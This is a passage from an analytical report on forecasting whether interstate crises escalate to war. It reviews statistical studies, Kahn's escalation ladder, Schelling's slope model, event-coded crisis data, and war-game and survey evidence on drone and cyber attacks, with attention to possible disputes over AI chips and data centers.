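| Minor quarrels that become crises | 10 | 90 |
| Wars | 6 | 14 |
| Wars per crisis | 30% | 14% |
| Wars per quarrel | 6% | 14% |

Among quarrels between states, those between two democracies are less than half as likely as others to lead to fighting. A researcher with data only on the quarrels that became crises would instead conclude that democracies are twice as dangerous to each other as other states are.

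Both rows of percentages are correct, and as with the base rates, which one to use depends on the stage the dispute has reached. If two democracies are already in a crisis and nobody knows how serious the dispute is, the 30 percent figure applies, but it does not show that democracy causes escalation.

Researchers often handle this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates two equations together, one for whether a dispute begins and one for whether it escalates, allowing for unmeasured causes that may affect both. Miller explains that the usual data suit this method badly. The standard setup records only whether a pair of states had a new dispute in a given year, but France and Italy had three in 1860, and the data contain more than 500 such cases. It also rates each dispute by its worst moment, which might come years after the start.

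The results on democracy are mixed. Gökçe describes two studies. In one, from 2000, William Reed found that joint democracy made disputes less likely to begin but had no relationship with whether they escalated to war. In the other, Senese found that disputes between democracies led to the use of force more often than other disputes did. Gökçe's own results changed with the choice of cases. In 39 percent of the disputes that began between 1993 and 2001, the first recorded act was a use of force. When Gökçe removed these disputes, joint democracy no longer made disputes less likely to begin, but it reduced escalation more than before.

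Evidence about disputes between two democracies matters little for a dispute between the United States and China, since only one of them is a democracy. It would matter more if the United States and a European ally had a dispute over chips. Disputes between democracies are rare, so one that became a crisis might be unusually serious.

### Rivalry and earlier hostility

States that have clashed before tend to clash again. In *Tipping Points*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2022) measured how much this pattern helps predict crises. For every pair of states with any recorded political interaction between 1995 and 2017, they tried to predict, month by month, whether a crisis would begin. They mainly used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the cases by the values of different variables.

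Three variables were far more useful than the rest. Two were the number of crisis ties each state had with other states, and the third was the total hostile activity between the pair over the previous 12 months. In other words, states that often get into crises are likely to get into another, especially with a state they have recently been hostile to.

The usefulness of crisis ties is probably overstated. Chen and colleagues describe calculating them over the entire period, which seems to mean that a country's score in 2000 could reflect a crisis in 2010, or even the crisis the model was meant to predict. The hostility totals do not have this problem, because they use only earlier months.

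The outcome in this model is the start of a crisis, and a long record of hostility does not necessarily make a new crisis more likely to end in war. *Assessing the Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez 2005) found that during the Cold War the chance of war first rose with the number of previous disputes between two states and then fell. Senese and Vasquez suggest that after many disputes, states "begin to ritualize their behaviour at levels short of war", so a later confrontation may follow a routine that both sides understand. Repeated disputes are therefore strong evidence that there will be another one, but ambiguous evidence about how it will end.

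### The balance of power and domestic pressure

Gökçe's review of the literature lists several studies which found that states of roughly equal strength were more likely to go to war with each other than unequal states. It also lists theorists who expected the opposite, because they thought a much stronger state has less to fear from attacking.

Chen and colleagues found that the balance of power did little to predict crises. They tested ratios of military spending, military personnel and economic output, along with recent changes in each. Only two economic measures, the relative size of the two economies and low output per person, helped much.

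The balance of power may affect the terms of a settlement rather than the chance that talks fail, because leaders can see it and adjust their demands to it. A state that would probably lose a war concedes more in negotiations, and its opponent asks for more. Similarly, a share price already reflects what everyone knows about a company. On this explanation, fighting is more likely when the two sides disagree about their relative strength, or when leaders have their own reasons to avoid a deal.

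One fear is that a state would attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a declining state may prefer to fight now because the rising state cannot credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger. Recent changes in military power were poor predictors in the model, which suggests that ordinary shifts in strength do not often set off crises. But the model includes nothing like a sudden and lasting technological advantage, so it is weak evidence about that case.

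Among pairs of states already at risk, measures of how democratic and stable the governments were were better predictors of when a crisis would begin. When Chen and colleagues looked only at pairs where at least one state was fairly authoritarian, all of their measures of hostile and cooperative actions also became useful. They reason that an insecure autocrat who backs down may lose power or worse, so a threat from such a leader is harder to retract. A democratic leader can change course at less risk, which makes threats from democracies less informative.

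Chen and colleagues use the example of the Third Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1995–96. The ICB dates the crisis from June 1995, when Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States for a university reunion. But Lee's office had told Beijing about the trip through a secret channel, Beijing gave no warning of consequences, and China took a month to announce missile tests. Chen and colleagues put the turning point later in June, when the Chinese military pressed President Jiang Zemin to take a harder line. Jiang had no military background and needed the military's support before a party congress in 1997, which no spending ratio would have revealed.

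A low democracy score, however, is a crude measure of insecurity because it groups a long-established one-party state with a junta that took power last year.

### Nuclear weapons

There is surprisingly little evidence on how nuclear weapons affect escalation. Senese and Vasquez tested whether territorial disputes, alliances, repeated disputes and arms buildups together make war more likely. They found full support for this in disputes from 1816 to 1945, but only partial support in those from 1946 to 1992. Nuclear deterrence may explain the difference, but the Cold War differed from earlier eras in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weapons.

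The direct approach would be to count crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, but the results would depend on how one classified a few cases. The most important is the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, both of which had nuclear weapons by 1999. The original dispute data treat it as a war that began in 1993. According to Miller, the death toll reaches about 1,000 only if one adds together years of small clashes, and the fighting in 1999 may have killed as few as 352 people.

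Suppose there had been 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. If Kargil does not count as a war and there were no other wars, the observed rate of war would be zero, but the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 16 percent. If Kargil was the only war, the observed rate would be 5 percent and the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as 24 percent. Forecasters have good reason to think that nuclear weapons make full-scale war less likely, but the record is too short to show by how much. Nor is it reassuring about serious clashes, which both India and Pakistan were evidently willing to risk.

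### The steps-to-war theory

A theory by the political scientist John Vasquez combines most of these features. Two states disagree over territory, and their leaders respond with the usual methods of power politics, finding allies and building up arms. This makes each side more fearful and hostile. As disputes recur, the two become lasting rivals. Each step raises the probability of war. The theory contradicts the maxim that preparing for war secures peace.

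Tests mostly support the steps-to-war explanation. *The Steps to War* covers disputes from 1816 to 2001 and reports that war becomes significantly more likely as the explanation's risk factors combine. *Alliances, Arms Buildups and Recurrent Conflict*, a separate test on the years 1919 to 1995, also found substantial support for the predicted interaction among territorial disputes, rivalry, repeated crises, military buildups and lopsided alliances.

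Slantchev was not persuaded that the steps cause war. States might arm and find allies because they already expect to fight, and leaders who want war might make territorial claims to win support for it. One of the book's tests also did not account for the order of events, so it would treat two states that fought a war, then armed and settled their next dispute peacefully, the same as two that armed first and then fought.

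Sample answered the first objection in two studies. *From Territorial Claim to War* (2014) examined the timing of steps in territorial claims from 1919 to 1995 and found clear differences between the claims that led to war and those that did not. In *Anticipating War?* (2016), Sample concedes that states do anticipate war, but finds that they make their final preparations only after relations have been deteriorating for some time, as the theory predicts. Expecting war would then be a late result of the process rather than its underlying cause.

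This is a reasonable reply, but timing cannot fully settle the question, because a government might privately expect war for a decade and arm slowly. The question matters less for forecasting than for policy. If states arm because they expect war, an arms race is still a warning sign, even if it doesn't cause the war. But whether arming itself makes war more likely would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to build up its own forces.

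Atkinson, Owsiak and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Steps to War*, asked whether the steps to war come in a typical order. They used path analysis, which estimates several equations at once to separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features. They found a typical sequence driven by territorial disagreements, which make war more likely both directly and by encouraging the other steps. Rasler and Thompson, who combined separate data on contested territory, rivalries and conflict, reported a different order, which ran against conventional expectations.

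Because of the indirect effects, multiplying likelihood ratios can overstate the risk of escalation. Suppose territory, rivalry and an arms race each have a ratio of 2.5, and the starting estimate is 10 percent. Multiplying all three ratios gives a forecast of about 63 percent, which is correct only if the features occur independently of one another both among disputes that escalate and among those that don't. If they always occurred together, the second and third would add no information, and the forecast should be about 22 percent. Since territorial disputes tend to lead to rivalry and arms races, the right forecast is somewhere in between, and probably well below 63 percent.

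### How well the models predict

A feature can be strongly associated with escalation and still be of little help in predicting the next case. The random forest built by Chen and colleagues is an example. Crises began in only 42 of the roughly 1.09 million pair-months in their data, or about one in 26,000. The model rated 87 pair-months as high risk, including all 42 in which crises began and 45 false alarms.

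Going from one in 26,000 to almost one in two is a large improvement, but a forecaster who acted on the model's warnings would still be wrong slightly more often than right. False alarms are hard to avoid with an event this rare, because even a tiny error rate across a million quiet months produces dozens of them.

The figures also flatter the model, because Chen and colleagues tested it on the same cases they had used to build it. When they fitted it to data up to 2007 and tested it on the years from 2008 to 2015, it did worse. Other models they review have similar limits:

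- Gleditsch and Ward's model of interstate disputes identified 125 cases as high-risk, and 44 of them, or 35 percent, led to a dispute.
- Blair and Sambanis's model of civil war identified 30 cases as high-risk, of which 13 led to war. It missed only two wars among the other 134 cases.
- An older model of political instability, which Bowlsby and colleagues tested on the years 2005 to 2014, predicted 6 of 17 cases.

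These models are much better at identifying situations where nothing will happen than at predicting which dangerous situations will turn violent. Chen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the conditions that make a crisis possible from the immediate causes that set one off. Alliances and power balances can show that relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba were tense in 1962, but not why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to put missiles in Cuba.

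Some uncertainty will remain however good the data become. States try to surprise each other, so they avoid moves an opponent would predict. There are also too few crises for machine learning to work well, with only about 500 in a century of ICB data. And the relationships between crisis variables and war change over time. Jenke and Gelpi found that different variables best explained the onset of war before 1914, between the world wars, and after 1945.

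## Do crises climb a ladder? Event-by-event records

Most of the features in these statistical models, such as a territorial claim or a long rivalry, are already present when a crisis begins. After that, a forecaster mostly receives news of moves, such as an ambassador going home, reservists reporting for duty or a patrol boat opening fire. The most familiar way to interpret these moves is as steps on an escalation ladder, each bringing the two sides closer to all-out war.

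### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, set out the best-known escalation ladder in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs in seven groups, separated by six thresholds at which Kahn thought the character of a conflict changed sharply.

| Group | Rungs | Example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis maneuvering | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations | Don't rock the boat |
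| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Significant mobilization | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Attack on a dam in the enemy's homeland | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Slow destruction of the enemy's weapons | City targeting |
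| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Uncontrolled "spasm" war | None |

Kahn called attacks on the home territory of the United States or the Soviet Union "central" attacks. His central sanctuary threshold is the understanding that neither country would strike the other's homeland, even if they were using nuclear weapons elsewhere.

More than half of the rungs lie above the "no nuclear use" threshold. A nuclear weapon can go off even earlier, at rung 15, which covers nuclear use that is accidental or that a government claims was accidental. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect magazine, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons from there on. Kahn wanted to counter the idea that any escalation would lead unstoppably to disaster. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, which reprints his descriptions of the rungs, includes a passage calling the ladder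 a "scenario generator". A planner could pick an incident and an aftermath, then use the rungs to imagine how one might lead to the other.

Kahn placed economic measures on widely separated rungs of his ladder. Legal but unfriendly acts are at rung 2, and embargoes can count as "legal harassment" at rung 7. A worldwide embargo or blockade is at rung 20, just below deliberate nuclear use, because he considered such continuous pressure especially escalatory. A ban on chip exports could plausibly fit any of these three rungs, depending on how much it covered and how many countries joined.

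Kahn pointed out many of the ladder's defects, and Rummel's *Comparative Dynamics of International Conflict* (1979), which compares several models of conflict, lists some of them. States may skip rungs, and they may go down as well as up. The way down may differ from the way up, because some conciliatory signals have no hostile counterpart. Kahn also called the ladder "in some senses an American rather than a Soviet ladder", so Moscow might have ranked the same acts differently.

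Kahn's descriptions of individual rungs contain other reservations. He put breaking off diplomatic relations at rung 10 but admitted that it could look frivolous in some circumstances. A state can also retaliate in a different part of the world, so that each act is fairly mild but the overall conflict is severe. Kahn suggested that an elevator was an equally useful metaphor. It stops at seven floors of a department store, and leaders choose among the options on each floor.

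Rummel adds that Kahn never tested the ladder on actual conflicts. The ladder also doesn't include settlement. Descending it returns the two sides to their usual hostility, with the original disagreement unresolved.

### Schelling's slope

By contrast, Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, compared the brink of war to a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The slope gets steeper further down, and nobody knows exactly where they will lose their footing.

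This helped explain how nuclear threats could work. A threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe, because the war would also destroy the country that made the threat. It is easier to believe that a leader will raise the risk of a war nobody wants and let that risk continue until the other side gives in. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

The American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 is the usual example. It pressured the Soviet Union by raising the risk of shooting at sea. Meanwhile, an American U-2 pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and warning systems reported missiles that did not exist.

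In the simplest mathematical version, a crisis has a constant daily chance *h* of getting out of control:

chance of war after *t* days = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

If the daily chance of war were 1 percent, a 13-day crisis would have about a 12 percent chance of ending in war. At 3 percent a day, the chance would be about 33 percent. The total chance grows each day the crisis lasts, even if neither government makes another move.

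The ladder and the slope overlap, since Kahn also treated escalation as a contest in taking risks and warned that a small crisis could suddenly get out of control. But a forecaster using the ladder would look mainly at the latest move, while one using the slope would look mainly at how long the crisis has lasted and how many armed units are close enough to make a mistake.

Schelling's argument depends on the possibility that war can start by accident. A policy roundtable from RJISSF, an international security forum, describes how influential this assumption has been and how historians have questioned it. The standard example is July 1914, when the great powers supposedly mobilized their way into a war that none of them had chosen. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that the leaders understood what mobilization meant and did not lose control. If most wars are deliberate, the daily chance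 of sliding into one is small, and the slope describes near misses better than actual wars.

### The ladder as a chain of probabilities

Kahn's many reservations make the ladder hard to prove wrong. A strict version is easier to test, and anyone who says that two states are "one step from war" is relying on something like it. It makes four claims:

- Moves come in order, from mild to severe.
- States seldom skip a rung.
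- Reaching one rung makes the next more likely.
- Thresholds hold, so conflicts stop at them more often than at other points.

If these claims were true, the chance of climbing from the first rung to rung *n* would be the product of the steps in between:

P(reach rung *n*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ₋₁

Suppose half of all threats lead to a display of force, 40 percent of displays lead to the use of force, and 30 percent of uses of force lead to serious fighting. A dispute that begins with a threat would have a 6 percent chance of serious fighting (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3).

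Suppose 40 percent of disputes open with the use of force, and the rest begin with a threat. The average chance of serious fighting is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.06, or about 16 percent. A forecaster who assumed every dispute began with a threat would underestimate that chance by a factor of 2.6.

States can also skip steps in the middle of a dispute. If another tenth of threats led straight to the use of force, the chance of serious fighting after a threat would rise from 6 to 9 percent. A third of the uses of force would then come without a prior display, so a forecaster who waited to see troops mobilize would miss them.

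### Disputes that open with force

The 40 percent in this example is close to the 39 percent (137 of 352) that Gökçe found for disputes from 1993 to 2001. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that threats and displays came first, and one, William Dixon, described immediate military hostilities as relatively rare. Crises show the same pattern as Gökçe's disputes. Almost half had a violent trigger, and those crises reached serious clashes or war far more often than the rest.

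Some of the 137 openings were less dramatic than "use of force" suggests. About 31 percent were clashes between regular forces, 29 percent were attacks, and 26 percent were seizures, which include holding private citizens for a day in contested territory. If seizures did not count as force, the share of disputes that opened with force would fall to about 29 percent.

The share may also be too high because of missing information. Gökçe found that disputes between poorer and more remote states were more likely to begin with force, and suspected that the sources had failed to report earlier threats. The international press may report a border clash but not the month of warnings before it.

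Opening with force did not usually lead to further escalation. Only 11 of the 137 disputes ended with a more severe act than the one they began with, and one of those became a war. In 72, the target did not respond with any military act. Opening with force also seldom got the initiator what it wanted. Ninety disputes ended in stalemate, and the initiator won only nine.

The 11 cases amount to 8 percent, and the underlying rate could plausibly be from 5 to 14 percent, well below the rates for crises. Gökçe does not give a matching figure for disputes that began with a threat, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether opening with force makes further escalation more or less likely.

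In 111 of the 137 cases, the two states shared a land border or were separated by less than 125 km of water. Neither state was a major power in 103 cases, and both were in only seven. A dispute between the United States and China would be unlike most of these cases.

### Recording crises move by move

To test whether crises climb a ladder, researchers need to know what each side did and in what order. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2022) presents such a record, built from the ICB project's written summaries of 471 crises. Coders read the summaries and recorded up to three events per sentence. For each event, they noted who took part, whether it was a thought, a statement or an action, and whether it was hostile or cooperative. The scheme covers 117 kinds of behaviour, including accusations and invasions.

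Two experts and two students usually coded each crisis, and another expert settled the sentences they disagreed on most. Experts agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the labels, and students agreed on 31 percent. Agreement rose to 73 percent after the team removed labels that lacked enough support. Some of the disagreement was almost unavoidable, because a threat to do something can also be a promise not to do it.

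The larger problem is that the summaries omit many events. For the Cuban missile crisis, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues collected 2,020 documents and listed 51 events that appeared in at least five of them. The ICB summary included 17 of these. For the 2014 crisis over Crimea and eastern Ukraine, the ICB summary included 23 of 30. An omitted event looks the same as a skipped rung, so a record like this will overstate how often states skip rungs.

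### What came early and what came late

In *What Is Escalation*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) used a larger version of this record to study how crises unfold. They added codings by a large language model and kept only details reported by two experts, or by one expert and the model. This left 15,487 events in 475 crises.

First they calculated the average position of each behaviour, from 0 at the start of a crisis to 1 at the end. Hostile acts such as accusations, demands, ultimatums and threats tended to come early, and cooperative acts such as offers, promises and acceptances tended to come late. The averages for the two groups barely overlapped.

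The finding that hostile acts come before friendly ones supports the ladder less than it seems to. An ICB crisis ends when the last leadership stops perceiving one, and that definition makes the final events likely to be peaceful. The strict ladder also requires mild hostile acts to come before severe ones, which the finding does not establish.

Next, the team tried to predict how much of a crisis was left. They treated each sentence that contained an event as one time step, which gave 7,126 steps in total and between 2 and 68 per crisis, with a median of 13. For each of 140 behaviours and details, they counted the steps since it had last occurred. They then estimated the number of steps remaining using gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They tested the method only on crises they had not used to fit it,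 which makes the results more trustworthy than a test on the same data would.

Finally, they estimated how much each behaviour had raised or lowered the predictions. They call a behaviour escalatory if it was associated with more time left in the crisis, whether or not the behaviour was violent.

| | Signs of a longer crisis | Signs that the end is near |
|---|---|---|
| Military acts | Mobilization, weapons test, declaration of war | Retreat, surrender, large gain of territory and, less strongly, battles and attacks |
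| Politics and diplomacy | New military alliance, change of leader, ultimatum, end of negotiations | Mediation, unconditional offer, acceptance and even rejection |
| Beliefs | Fears, territorial aims | Perception of victory or defeat |

A new military alliance, which most people would call cooperative, was the strongest sign that a crisis would last longer, while battles, the most obviously hostile acts, were a sign that it would end soon.

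Douglass and colleagues explain this with bargaining theories of war. A battle gives both sides evidence about who would win, which can settle the disagreement that led them to fight. A new alliance adds uncertainty, because neither side can be sure how much the ally will help. This explanation is plausible, but the paper is inconsistent about what happens when a third party enters a war. The results section lists this among the signs of a longer crisis, while the discussion lists it among the shocks that may end one quickly.

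For a forecaster, the study's main weakness is that it measures how long a crisis lasts instead of how violent it is. If one state overran another in a week, the crisis might be short, and the invasion would count as de-escalatory. The finding about battles may therefore partly reflect crises that ended because one side had decisively defeated the other, and it does not mean that a battle makes a large war less likely.

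Each time step is also a sentence in the summary, not a day. One sentence might cover an hour in Washington and the next a month of stalemate, so the number of steps left depends on how detailed the summary is. Mediation also tends to appear near the end of summaries, which Douglass and colleagues acknowledge could make it look more useful than it was. They stress that their results are correlations, and mediators may arrive when both sides are already tired of the dispute.

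Their reconstruction of the Cuban missile crisis shows how misleading a single move can be. The crisis's predicted length was falling, partly because of signs of withdrawal and mediation, but it rose sharply after Soviet forces shot down the U-2. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles the next day.

The team also sorted the crises by how their predictions changed over time. The stepwise climb of the ladder model was only one of several common patterns. Other crises resolved almost at once, went down in steps, or began to settle before turning hostile again.

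### Does one step make the next more likely?

Even if severe acts often follow mild ones, the mild ones may not have caused them. Suppose half of all disputes are serious and have a 60 percent chance of escalating at each stage, while the other half are minor and have a 10 percent chance. The average chance of a first step is 35 percent. Most disputes that take that step are serious, so the chance of a second is about 53 percent, and of a third about 59 percent. The chance of further escalation rises with each step, although no step affects what follows. As with arms races, a forecaster can use this pattern without knowing what causes what, because a dispute that has already escalated twice is probably serious.

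Quincy Wright, a scholar of war, published a different model, centred on the stakes, in the same year as Kahn's book. In his equations, hostility grows with a state's perceived interest in the dispute and the forces at hand, and shrinks with the expected costs and international pressure for peace. The balance of long-run power and each side's vulnerability to destruction also matter. Wright applied the equations to 45 conflicts, using numbers that were partly educated guesses. Rummel later reanalyzed the variables and found that escalation depended most on perceived national interests, which fits the high escalation rate of crises over a state's existence.

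Two older theories disagree about how a state responds to a strong threat. In the deterrence model, it backs down. In the spiral model, it becomes frightened or angry and makes a threat of its own. Douglass and colleagues did not find support for the classic form of either model. They saw little sign of states backing down because a rival had escalated, and concluded that states more often mirror each other, escalating when the other side does and calming down when it does. They cite related work by Beardsley and colleagues on the opening moves of crises as consistent with this.

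In *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation*, Murauskaite analyzed ICB data on 360 foreign policy crises from 1963 to 2015 and also found that defenders tended to match their challengers. Crises that began with a proxy, usually an armed group acting for a state, were the most violent. The proxy opened with violence in 71 of 81 such cases. States were also more likely to respond violently to a proxy than to another state, even when the proxy's first act was peaceful, so defenders did not always match their challengers.

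The type of government made some difference too. Democracies escalated in 39 of 85 cases after an autocracy moved against them, but in only 3 of 16 after another democracy did. With just 16 cases, the underlying rate between democracies could plausibly be from 7 to 43 percent.

A conflict would stay at the same level if every state only matched its rival, but an occasional stronger response is enough to push it higher. If a state matched the last move 80 percent of the time, did less 10 percent of the time and did more 10 percent of the time, the chance of at least one stronger response in ten responses would be about 65 percent. That chance grows with the number of responses, which is another reason to worry about long crises.

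### Do thresholds hold?

The best evidence for thresholds comes from individual cases. In *Reconstructing the Ladder*, Lo, Ng and Lo point out that Kahn never explained how rungs appear or disappear. They attribute these changes to geography, military capabilities, public statements and habits of behaviour, which all differ from one pair of states to another.

China and India have unusually clear limits on fighting along their disputed Himalayan border. Agreements have restricted the use of firearms there since 1996, and soldiers have mostly fought with fists, stones and improvised weapons. In June 2020, a fight in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers without gunfire, and neither government went to war.

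China also kept its air force out of ground operations south of the 38th parallel during the Korean War, and largely out of the border wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. This may have been deliberate restraint, but Lo and colleagues note that the air force was also weak and disorganized, so an outsider could easily have mistaken weakness for a self-imposed limit.

States can remove limits as well as create them. After militants linked to Pakistan attacked India's parliament in 2001, India took so long to mobilize that Pakistan had time to prepare. India then developed plans for quick, limited strikes that it hoped would stay below Pakistan's threshold for using nuclear weapons. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, which many analysts saw as an attempt to lower that threshold and deter such strikes.

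Thresholds are weakest when the two sides disagree on where they are. Murauskaite notes that both sides in a crisis often see themselves as the victim and point to different events as the first unacceptable act. Early in a crisis, neither may yet know what the other will tolerate. They would have the same problem with a kind of target that has no history of attacks, such as a data center in peacetime.

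The war in Ukraine is a useful test of the ladder's order. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) matched the war's first eight months to Kahn's rungs and concluded that the ladder held up well. Russia issued threats, massed troops and staged confrontations before it invaded. But Ukraine broke off diplomatic relations (rung 10) only when the large conventional war (rung 12) had begun, and rungs 7 and 11 do not appear in the account. An analyst who can choose among 44 rungs, and can call an annexation a "de facto" declaration of war, can make almost any war seem to follow the ladder.

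The war in Ukraine has since crossed one of the thresholds out of order. Kahn placed attacks on a superpower's homeland higher on his ladder than the first deliberate use of nuclear weapons, and gave bridges, dams and uranium enrichment plants as possible targets. By October 2026 Ukraine had struck many targets inside Russia, including data centers, and Russia had not used a nuclear weapon. So the threshold against nuclear use can evidently hold after a nuclear state's territory is attacked. But Kahn was thinking of two nuclear superpowers, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so this does not show what would happen if the United States struck Russia.

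### What is left of the ladder

Grievances, threats and preparations tend to come before heavy fighting, so a mobilization is a reasonable warning sign. But too many disputes and crises begin with violence to support the claim that states seldom skip rungs. A week without mobilizations is therefore weak evidence that an attack is not coming.

Thresholds still make sense as limits that particular states have worked out between themselves, but not as steps in a universal sequence. Before relying on a threshold, a forecaster should look for a case in which the same two states reached it and stopped.

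It is still plausible for forecasting that each step makes the next more likely, if only because serious disputes go further than minor ones, but the available studies do not show how much more likely. It would be better to estimate the chance of serious fighting directly from a dispute's current stage, including the chance of a sudden jump, than to multiply the probabilities of each step in a chain. Researchers could make these estimates from the individual events that Gibler and Miller have recorded.

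## Surveys, experiments and war games

Even a complete record of past crises would contain few cyber attacks and drone strikes. An intrusion into a computer network may never become public. Researchers try to fill this gap by inventing crises and recording how people respond.

In a survey experiment, each respondent reads a randomly assigned version of a short scenario. If half read that an enemy shot down a drone and half read that it shot down a crewed plane, a consistent difference between the groups' answers should come from that detail. In a war game, players discuss a scenario and choose a response, often as a team. War games are slow and expensive, so samples tend to be small, but observers can record the players' reasons.

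Survey experiments and war games are more useful for comparing situations than for estimating how often governments escalate, because participants don't put lives at risk with their decisions or have to face voters or generals afterwards.

### How experts rank new means of attack

*Evaluating Escalation* (Lin-Greenberg, 2023) surveyed foreign policy experts from several countries and used their answers to build a new escalation ladder. Kahn's ladder has no rungs for cyber operations or drones. On the new ladder, actions that are more physically present and visible rank higher. By this logic, a hidden cyber operation ranks below an air strike, and a drone strike ranks below the same strike by a crewed aircraft.

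Lin-Greenberg concludes that the widely used dispute data need finer categories. On Gibler and Miller's scale, for example, nearly all violence short of war falls under a single level, "use of force", so shooting down a drone gets the same number as shooting down a crewed plane.

This matters more as the mix of weapons changes. Suppose that 20 percent of incidents with crewed forces lead to serious fighting, but only 5 percent of incidents with drones do. If 80 of 100 past incidents involved crewed forces and the rest involved drones, the average rate is 17 percent. If 80 of the next 100 involve drones, the rate will fall to 8 percent, although neither kind has become safer. A forecaster who used the old average would estimate the danger at about twice its actual level.

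The ranking gives only an order, so it does not show whether a drone strike is slightly or much less escalatory than a crewed one. It also records experts' judgments of actions rather than governments' responses to them.

### Drones and crewed aircraft

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have reacted more strongly because the jet had a crew, but it may also have done so because this was the second shootdown in a row.

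In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested the explanation by randomly assigning 28 players with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the territory of a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

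All three teams that had lost a crew proposed a military strike, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four drone teams proposed a strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

If the type of aircraft made no difference, chance would produce a split this clean only once in 35 times. But with so few teams, the chance that a team would propose a strike could plausibly be as high as 49 percent after the loss of a drone and as low as 44 percent after the loss of a crew.

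The transcripts help explain the result. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". These players still worried about looking weak, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, so they looked for a visible response that would not kill anyone. Two of the three teams that had lost a crew also feared unwanted escalation, but they proposed strikes anyway.

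The game changed two things at once, because the crewed version also included four deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran a survey experiment with 158 American officers that varied whether the pilot died, fell into enemy hands or escaped. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average, officers who read about the loss of a drone chose milder responses than those who read about the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

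The three teams' choices do not show that a government will always retaliate for a lost crew. President Kennedy held back after a U-2 pilot was killed over Cuba in 1962, although he was ready to attack the missile sites if they fired on more planes. The United States mobilized forces but did not strike after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans. Lin-Greenberg warns that players may take more risks than real decision-makers would. The difference in retaliation rates between drones and crewed aircraft is more reliable than either rate.

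Restraint after drone losses could also make such losses more common. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expected no retaliation. If each incident were half as likely to escalate but incidents were three times as frequent, the total risk of escalation would rise by half.

These results are about attacks on drones and do not cover attacks by drones. The players were restrained because their side had lost only a machine. A drone that hits a data center may kill the people inside, which would put the victim's government closer to the position of the teams that had lost a crew.

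### Responses to cyber attacks

People might judge a cyber attack only by the damage it does, or by its method as well. If only the damage matters, a hacker who shuts down a power station should provoke the same response as a bomber that does the same.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested these theories in 2019 and found support for the second. The public was less willing to retaliate against a cyber operation than against a physical attack with the same effects, according to a literature review in *Responding to Uncertainty*, another study of attitudes to retaliation. Kreps and Schneider call such a gap a firebreak, after the cleared strips that stop forest fires. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, describes an experiment of this kind in which Americans read about cyber, air or nuclear attacks that caused the same deaths or financial losses.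 Respondents were less likely to support retaliation for the cyber attack, and they hesitated to use force even if the cyber attack had killed thousands.

Among cyber attacks, the amount of damage still affects public support for retaliation. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people in three countries television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. The review in *Responding to Uncertainty* cites this study and one other as evidence that the public supports retaliation when a cyber attack kills people. It contrasts this with interference in elections, where people prefer restraint.

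The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave, who found that support for harsh retaliation rose unevenly with the damage. Respondents demanded the most drastic retaliation after large numbers of deaths, but billions of dollars in economic damage drew about the same response as several deaths. Respondents also took into account who had launched the attack. The finding about economic damage is the most relevant of these to disputes over AI, because an attack on a large data center could easily cost billions without killing anyone.

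*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) also found, in an experiment with 2,025 Americans, that support for retaliation fell as evidence of the attacker's identity became less certain. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that whether an attack is covert affects support for retaliation more than its method or the damage it does. On this evidence, a government that could not prove who had sabotaged its AI laboratory would face less public pressure to respond.

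A state can also respond with a cyber attack. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) found that the public accepts even a trivial cyber attack as fulfilling a leader's threat to use force. This gives leaders a way out of a crisis. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States reportedly responded with a cyber attack instead of an air strike.

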